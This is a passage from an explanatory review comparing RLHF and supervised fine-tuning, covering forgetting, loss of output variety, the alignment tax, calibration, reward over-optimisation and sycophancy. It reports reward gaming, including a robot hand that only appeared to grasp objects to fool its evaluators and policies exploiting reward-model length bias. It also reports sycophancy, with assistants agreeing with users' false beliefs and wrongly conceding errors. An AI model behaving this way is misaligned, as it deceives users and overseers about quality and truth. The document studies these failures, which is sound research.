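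| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty, which might have protected the other abilities, made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Learning from the model's own current answers mattered more. SFT on answers the starting model had written still caused a lot of forgetting, but having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

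A task often has many good solutions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. SFT moves the model towards whichever solution the demonstrators used.

They illustrate this with a small image classifier that has to name any even digit when it sees an even one. Suppose it sees a handwritten 4 and gives "4" a probability of 50%, "6" 10% and "7" 40%. Training that rewards correct guesses can eliminate "7" and leave "4" and "6" in their original proportions, at 83% and 17%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.51. Perfectly copying demonstrations that all use the label "6" gives a divergence of 2.30. Both methods make the classifier always correct on this image, but copying changes it much more.

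In this experiment, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot another task, recognising clothes. The corresponding figure for language models was 71%. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the classifier least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a classifier trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. The choice of labels therefore affected forgetting more than the use of SFT did.

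Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large change on one task disrupts others. Both teams used rewards that a program could check, and RLHF may not preserve abilities as well as training with those rewards does.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

A model trained on demonstrations sees what to do, but is never told that something it would have done is wrong. Goldberg argues that this is a serious limitation, because a careless demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples. For example, if the rule is "powers of two" and the demonstrator shows 2, 4 and 8, a learner who concludes that the rule is "even numbers" will never see a demonstration that contradicts it. A learner who can suggest 6 and be told that it is wrong discovers the mistake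 at once.

The argument depends on the feedback being truthful, and a reward model is sometimes wrong about what people want. The argument also can't explain the Reddit result, since DPO learned from rejected summaries too and still did worse.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether negative feedback explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. On a set of chemistry questions, they compared four training methods that differed in where the answers came from and whether they included wrong ones.

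| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model's own | yes | low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | the model's own | no | low |
| SimPO | fixed, from other sources | yes | high |
| SFT | fixed, from other sources | no | high |

Negative feedback made little difference to forgetting, but it may help a model learn the task. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Because they gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, it strengthened correct answers and ignored wrong ones. REINFORCE preserved other abilities nearly as well as GRPO, but it raised Llama's score on the arithmetic game by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. GRPO also rescales its rewards within each group of answers, so negative feedback may not explain the whole difference.

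Negative feedback is only useful if someone or something has judged which answers are good and which are bad. SPIN is a method that treats the demonstration as the better answer and whatever the model writes as the worse one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, on average, a version of SPIN makes the same updates as ordinary SFT. The model produces answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so the effects of penalising all of them cancel out.

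### What changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same reasoning problems, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features (recurring patterns).

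Most features were about equally strong in the base model and the trained ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly added many specialised features that then changed little, whereas reinforcement learning changed the features less and more gradually. The models' scores followed the same pattern. SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on mathematics problems from 40.0% to 69.2% but reduced its score on common-sense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score to 71.4% and reduced the common-sense score only slightly, to 76.1%.

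The researchers also collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, and found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model across all the tasks. Turning these features off made that model significantly worse, and strengthening them made the base model better, even on tasks not used to find them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and saw the effect.

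It is less clear what the features do. The smaller base model, Qwen3-4B, scored 20.1% on the common-sense questions, about the same as guessing among five options, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. As with some of Hou and colleagues' low scores, the first score may have been low because the answers were unusable, so some of the features could control how the model responds to a question instead of how it reasons. The experiment also concerns reasoning tasks, and training with a reward model based on human preferences might strengthen different features.

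### A mathematical guarantee and its assumptions

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much worse a trained policy can be than the best possible one, averaged over all the prompts it might receive. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve it.

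The proof assumes that the reward is linear. Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, a) = θ₁φ₁(x, a) + θ₂φ₂(x, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, a)

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer, the φs are the features and the θs are the weights that training has to find. The proof also assumes feature coverage, which means that combinations of features from the training prompts can almost reproduce those of any new prompt and answer, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

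Assuming feature coverage removes much of the difficulty of generalisation. If a new kind of request depends on a feature that never varied in training, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes that training and test prompts come from the same source, so it covers new questions only if they are of a familiar kind.

Even for familiar questions, the theorem leaves out the reward model, the part of RLHF that most often goes wrong. Li and colleagues assume that training has access to the true reward for every answer, so n is the number of prompts, not the number of human comparisons. They warn that a linear reward may not capture complex human preferences, and that people who rely on the guarantee where safety matters could underestimate errors.

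The guarantee also requires a great deal of training. With the usual method of updating on one prompt at a time, the policy needs about n⁴ steps to reach the n^(−1/2) rate. For the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, that would be nearly a billion billion steps, while OpenAI used 500 batches of answers. The experiments are simulations with small sets of features and do not compare RLHF with SFT. The theorem shows that RLHF can generalise under favourable conditions, but gives no reason to think that RLHF generalises better than SFT.

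### How much there is to explain

A more sceptical view is that good SFT already achieves most of what RLHF does, and that RLHF mainly corrects for the fact that the model is trained on human text but has to continue its own when it generates an answer. On this view, practising on its own answers teaches the model to cope with its small mistakes, and the reward model adds little.

Part of the case rests on a chart in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, which shows the reward scores of successive versions. An SFT model trained to copy answers from Meta's annotators already scored close to the RLHF versions and far above a model labelled "Mix". According to the caption, the versions run from SFT models towards RLHF, so "Mix" was probably another SFT model trained on different demonstrations, rather than the base model. In that case the chart shows how much the choice of demonstrations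 matters, but not how much SFT improved on the base model, so it can't show that copying accounted for most of the improvement.

Meta's developers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chart. They noted that the worst answers gradually disappeared during RLHF, and attributed this to the reward model quickly learning to give low scores to the careless answers that SFT copies. They also argued that copying limits a model to the skill of its best annotators. Many of them had preferred supervised training when the project began, but came to see RLHF as highly effective, particularly for its cost.

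A small difference in reward scores can also matter a lot to people. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% win rate, the same as InstructGPT's against the SFT model.

Kirk and colleagues' results on summaries are more direct evidence against the sceptical view, because best-of-16 beat RLHF there without training the policy to recover from its own mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward model that picks one answer out of 16 will also discard answers that went wrong partway through. Swamy and colleagues add that learning to recover from mistakes should matter less for a language model than for a car or a robot, because a language model can't delete a bad token.

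### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations are compatible. Training on a model's own answers could keep it close to its starting point, and the smaller changes that Shi and colleagues found in its features could be another sign of this. The two measurements are not interchangeable, since changes in internal activity accounted for only about half the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, far less than the KL divergence did. Swamy and colleagues could also be right that judges are easier to learn than writers, because their explanation concerns how a model acquires new preferences, not how it keeps old abilities. Goldberg's argument also fits with theirs, since a judge makes it possible to tell a model that it is wrong.

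It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from training a model on its own answers and how much from using a separate reward model. Researchers could test this by having one policy write all the answers, then ranking them once with an ordinary reward model and once with the policy's own DPO scores. Swamy and colleagues did something similar with best-of-n sampling. Selecting a DPO policy's summaries by its own scores improved them, but selecting them with an ordinary reward model improved them significantly more. The next step would be to train one policy on each set of rankings and test both on new subjects.

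Researchers could test the sceptical view by having human writers correct the model's own drafts from the point where each one went wrong, then training the model to copy the corrections, as in the remedy for drifting cars. If RLHF mainly repairs the mismatch between training and use, this method should work about as well as RLHF for the same amount of human time.

The explanations from Swamy and colleagues and from Razin and colleagues predict different results on tasks where correct answers are hard to find but can be written in only one or two ways. The route problem would be such a task if every route had to start from the same point, and the policy would sometimes succeed on small enough networks. If training an ordinary reward model first helps because judging answers is simpler than writing them, the resulting policy should find more correct routes than a DPO policy. If it helps because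 ordinary reward models cope better with paraphrases, the two policies should find about the same number. The predictions reverse for a task such as agreeing with a statement, which is easy and can be worded in many ways.

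## What RLHF costs in variety and other abilities

In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, but the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike. This is a problem for someone who wants ten different story ideas, or who uses one model to write varied attacks that expose another model's weaknesses. It also limits best-of-n sampling, because picking the best of 16 samples helps little when they are nearly identical.

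### Measuring variety

Kirk and colleagues measured variety in three ways. The first counts the different sequences of one to five words in a set of answers and corrects for a bias towards short answers. The second uses a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how dissimilar the lists are on average. The third uses another model to judge whether a sentence from one answer contradicts or follows from a sentence in another, with more contradictions meaning more variety. For example, "He should apologise" and "He owes her an apology" differ in wording but hardly in meaning, while "He did nothing wrong" takes a different position.

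Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Comparing the 16 summaries of one post shows how much a model's responses to the same request vary. Comparing one summary from each post shows whether the model writes in much the same way whatever the post is about.

RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning. The reduction was much smaller across summaries of different posts, and the logical measure showed no meaningful difference in either case. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's in wording and meaning, even though the reward model used in RLHF had chosen them, so that model's preferences alone can't explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled one another. Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer where many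 would do.

The researchers found the same pattern in the older OPT models, but no clear difference between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit answers of about a sentence, work badly on longer ones. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence only for short summaries.

Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 1.0, and found that as the penalty increased, summaries of the same post became more alike and generally worse. They don't explain why. The training objective is an unlikely cause, because a stronger penalty moves the ideal policy closer to the SFT model, which is more varied, and so should restore some variety. The cause is more probably how PPO optimises that objective with a limited number of sampled answers.

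### How the objective favours one kind of answer

Even perfect training can remove variety, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They start from the ideal policy, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and work out how it treats any two answers A and B:

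π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give answers A and B, but the reward model scores A 0.1 points higher. With β at InstructGPT's value of 0.02, the ideal policy gives A 148 times as often as B. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. A reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference can eliminate a good answer.

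Verifiable rewards often give every correct answer the same score. The exponential factor for any two correct answers is then 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If that model gave one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the ideal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer. Most produced 1, which the base model already preferred.

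The theory explains only part of this collapse. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s, but one of them disappeared. Chance in sampling could explain the rest, because on-policy training reinforces whichever correct answer the model happens to write, making that answer more likely to appear again.

GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just large enough to offset their lower probability under that model. If one good answer is 15 times rarer than another and β is 0.02, its bonus is 0.02 × log 15, or about 0.05 points. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

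They also tried the remedy on open-ended chat, using a reward model. The base model gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. After ordinary reinforcement learning the average was between 3.9 and 4.0, a change well within the margin of error, so collapse was much milder than in the number task. The two versions of the remedy reached 4.1 and 4.6, and both scored higher than ordinary training on a second reward model not used in training. However, a separate measure of variety in meaning fell after every kind of training.

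Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty contributes to the loss of variety. The usual penalty averages over the policy's answers, so it does little to discourage leaving answers out. If the reference model gives four answers equally often and the policy gives only one of them, the penalty is β × log 4, or about 0.03 points when β is 0.02. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead would make the penalty infinite. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this choice matters less than the size of β and the differences in reward, provided that the model can represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model can't represent its target, the usual penalty drives the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and argues that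 the penalty only counteracts it.

### Counting only the good answers

Because random text is extremely varied but useless, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety and quality together in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that described a program's input, such as lists of four numbers, but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

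Models trained on preferences, whether by DPO or reinforcement learning, scored higher on this combined measure than base models and generally higher than SFT models. Among valid programs alone, however, their output was more repetitive than that of the SFT models. They still scored higher on the combined measure because they produced many more valid programs. As an invented example, suppose an SFT model writes 12 valid programs, 9 of them different, and an RLHF model writes 28, 14 of them different. The RLHF model's programs are more repetitive, but the user still gets five more distinct ones.

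The combined score may exaggerate this advantage. Shypula and colleagues define it as the share of pairs of programs that differ, and they count a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program in half its attempts, and broken ones otherwise, would score about 0.5, while one that did so in only a tenth of its attempts would score about 0.2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from writing working programs more often, not from writing more varied ones.

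The researchers also gave the models 100 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the stories. Preference-trained models again did better on quality and variety combined. They used more varied wording than SFT models in stories but less varied wording in programs, so variety of wording in one kind of task is a poor guide to variety of wording in another.

Losing variety among good answers can still reduce the chance of solving a hard problem when a user makes many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, its first-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from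 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers think this happened because most of the training was on problems the model could already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further practice can't improve that measure but can still make its solutions more alike. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more difficult problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Reinforcement learning therefore narrowed the model partly because of the choice of problems and the length of training.

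### Which stage of training removes variety

SFT can remove variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces variety through the training of three versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Two of them went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. Variety fell most sharply during SFT in the version that copied answers from just two other models, and during DPO in the version that had demonstrations from a broader range of sources.

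Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reversed a modest part of the narrowing that DPO had caused. This is another case where a penalty meant to keep a model close to its starting point may not protect variety, because the starting point may already be narrow. Asking the models to skip their written reasoning made them less accurate but did not restore the lost variety.

How much harm the narrowing did also depended on the task. Variety fell almost entirely through the removal of wrong answers on some tasks, and mostly because correct answers became more alike on others. Removing wrong answers is an improvement, but a measure of variety that ignores quality counts both changes as losses.

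### Answering from another point of view

A model can favour one view by default and still argue for another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model to favour one view by default also damages its ability to express the other. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to choose one side, then tested them with neutral prompts and with explicit instructions to follow one side or the other.

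With neutral prompts, the models increasingly chose the side they had been trained on. They also became worse at taking the opposite side when asked. Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and carried over to dilemmas about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. They also carried over to answers in the models' own words, although the loss of steerability appeared later for these answers.

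Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. On questions where the models could not adopt a given view when instructed to, they usually also failed to identify which of two answers expressed it. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the models' default views unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a model's default view without losing its ability to express others.

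In this experiment a stronger KL penalty helped, unlike in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. Dierking and colleagues' RLHF models only chose between supplied answers, so the researchers could calculate the average reward and the penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples. That fits the suspicion that sampling caused Kirk and colleagues' surprising result, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

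The training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect does not carry over to commercial models, which learn from many kinds of data. But ordinary preference data can create similar pressure. If 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% the other, the Bradley–Terry rule gives a reward gap of 0.20. With β at 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by more than 20,000, so the model can give that answer almost every time even though only a slight majority of labellers preferred it.

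### The alignment tax

Training on feedback can also weaken abilities unrelated to the feedback, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues observed it in InstructGPT on standard language tasks. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. The third column of scores is for a version trained with PPO alone, and the last is for the final InstructGPT model, which had an extra term in its training objective.

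| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone lowered all four scores, leaving three well below the SFT model's. In later experiments, reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than SFT, but those experiments used rewards a program could check. Some of the apparent loss may be due to style, because the reading tests compare an answer's words with those of a short reference answer, and a model that had learned to reply in full sentences could lose points for correct answers. The PPO model did better than GPT-3 on a test of whether one statement follows from another, scoring 71.1%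 against 61.4%.

To repair the losses, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. It did this by adding a term to the usual objective:

γ × average of [ log π(t) ]

where t is a piece of that text and γ sets how much it counts. The added term is ordinary next-token prediction, so the model kept practising its original task while it learned to please the reward model. OpenAI set γ at 27.8. Labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as before, but training took twice as long.

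The added term recovered most of the losses in the table, but it worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8, PPO alone 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2. Training the model to copy demonstrations had apparently caused most of that loss before reinforcement learning began, and the added term recovered little of it.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to restore the lost abilities by strengthening the KL penalty. They tested this on their smallest model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference model and raising β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for a translation, the penalty does little to directly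 prevent the policy from becoming worse at translating French. The original training text covers far more subjects, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training on it was critical.

They worried that a high alignment tax would give developers a reason to use less aligned models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a base model's score on general tests after safety training, and still treats it as a problem to solve.

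More recent evidence suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes replacing 5% of a model's training data with material meant to instil beneficial traits. The resulting model scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 71.5% and 23.4% for a model trained with the same amount of computing power but without that material. It was also slightly better at following instructions. Both models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that the added material did no measurable harm, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning as a whole did any.

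### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether that confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer or a confidence level it states in words. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves.

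The same reweighting that removes variety can explain this overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on a set of questions, and A is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores A 0.1 points higher, the ideal policy with β at 0.02 raises A's probability to 99.6%. A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research that attributes miscalibration to this kind of collapse, in which a model neglects alternatives that might be correct.

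Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes a way to reduce this effect without retraining the model. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat model was more sensitive than its base model to how a question was phrased.

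Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that when instruction-tuned models were asked to state their confidence, it was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Later research found that stated confidence also tends to be too high.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards, which does not rely on human feedback, also makes models more overconfident in mathematics. Every model tested had a calibration error above 0.3 even before that training, meaning its confidence and accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points on average. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarding a Qwen model for agreeing with wrong answers also seemed to worsen its calibration, but the change was not statistically significant.

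Developers can directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but this does not always produce a useful range of estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models kept stating the same few high figures after such training. Supervised training in calibration before reinforcement learning spread the figures out and reduced the calibration error, while accuracy stayed about the same.

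## Where the reward departs from what people want

Some failures come from errors in the reward, though a model can also lose variety and calibration when the reward reflects what people want. Suppose the best summary of a long report would be short and accurate. A labeller with only a few minutes can't check every claim and approves the summary that seems to cover the most. The approved summaries tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to score long summaries higher. Training then rewards the policy for adding sentences, whether or not they are useful or true. Each step adds an error, but a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

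In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided these errors into tractable ones, which developers could solve while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a different method to solve fully. Hasty or careless labelling is tractable. So is missing information, as when people judged a robot hand from flat images and it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second camera angle would probably have shown that the hand wasn't holding the object.

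People can be misled, and they judge very difficult work badly even with plenty of time. Casper and colleagues consider both problems fundamental. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from labels that are all correct. Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary between fundamental problems and other problems is not sharp, and developers can reduce a fundamental problem without removing it.

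Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is, so they can also rank the worse answer first. In an example from the same survey, answer A is always worth 1 to labellers. Answer B is worth 10, but labellers overlook its merits 60% of the time and then value it at 0. They choose A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. If labellers had scored each answer by its value to them, B would have averaged 4 and A 1.

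### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model for summaries. They trained several policies against an early version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with Reddit users' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it also happens when the reward is a fixed formula. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

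The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Across all the edits, the reward model favoured the improved version only 1.3 percentage points less often than people did. An error that hardly affects average accuracy can still do a lot of damage in training, because the policy can exploit it in every answer it writes. In this project, the 48-token limit on summaries kept that damage small.

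### How fast the fall comes

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such a curve precisely would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them. They treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the policies' answers.

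Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a larger a, the gold score improves faster at first, and with a larger b, the reward model's errors cancel that improvement sooner.

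For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table applies the formula with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The improvement peaks when d equals a/(2b), here 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Sampling 16 answers gives nearly 80% of the maximum improvement. A developer would have to sample about 200 billion answers to lose the improvement entirely. Over-optimisation is therefore a mild danger for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point.

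Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which can't be right.

Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons were harder to exploit. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved them, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the reward model.

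The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average should then be only 1 point better than average, because selecting high scores favours answers whose scores were raised by noise. But true quality would still rise with the score, just more slowly. The fall in true quality means either that the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or that the reward model is wrong in some more systematic way.

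The gold model replaces the labellers, so the experiment measures only the error that a reward model adds to any already in its labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that writes long answers counts as a success.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and finds that it fits well. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. In the same study, correcting for length during training changed how win rates varied with KL divergence, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

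A developer still can't use these formulas to work out how many comparisons a longer training run needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

### Telling users what they want to hear

A better reward model would only reproduce the labellers' own mistakes more faithfully. The most studied mistake is a preference for answers that agree with the user. A language model that learns this preference becomes sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when it is false.

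Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, the assistant often apologised. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer could reduce accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

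To find out whether people had rewarded this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The predictions were correct 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the labellers' bias towards agreement was small.

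The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by picking each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096. People, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on hard misconceptions.

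Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling made the model less likely to follow a user's suggestion to a wrong answer or repeat a user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

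Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model read, which made it consistently select less sycophantic answers. They also compared Claude 2's ordinary reward model with a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and had the reward model and the perfect judge each select one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the perfect judge. The perfect judge presumably failed only when none of the answers was truthful, so in about two thirds of its failures the reward model passed over a truthful answer.

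In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models through SFT and preference training to release. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Those versions include models that had been through SFT but not preference training, so preference comparisons can't be the only cause. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

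Sycophancy figures from different studies are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that the research does not test whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic.

### When training makes agreement more common

A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this happens, starting from the ideal policy, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Consider a prompt in which the user has expressed a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. They prove that training makes agreement more common if and only if

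average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

Both averages weight answers by how often the reference model gives them. With very light training, when β is large, the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With heavier training, a few very high scores can determine the result.

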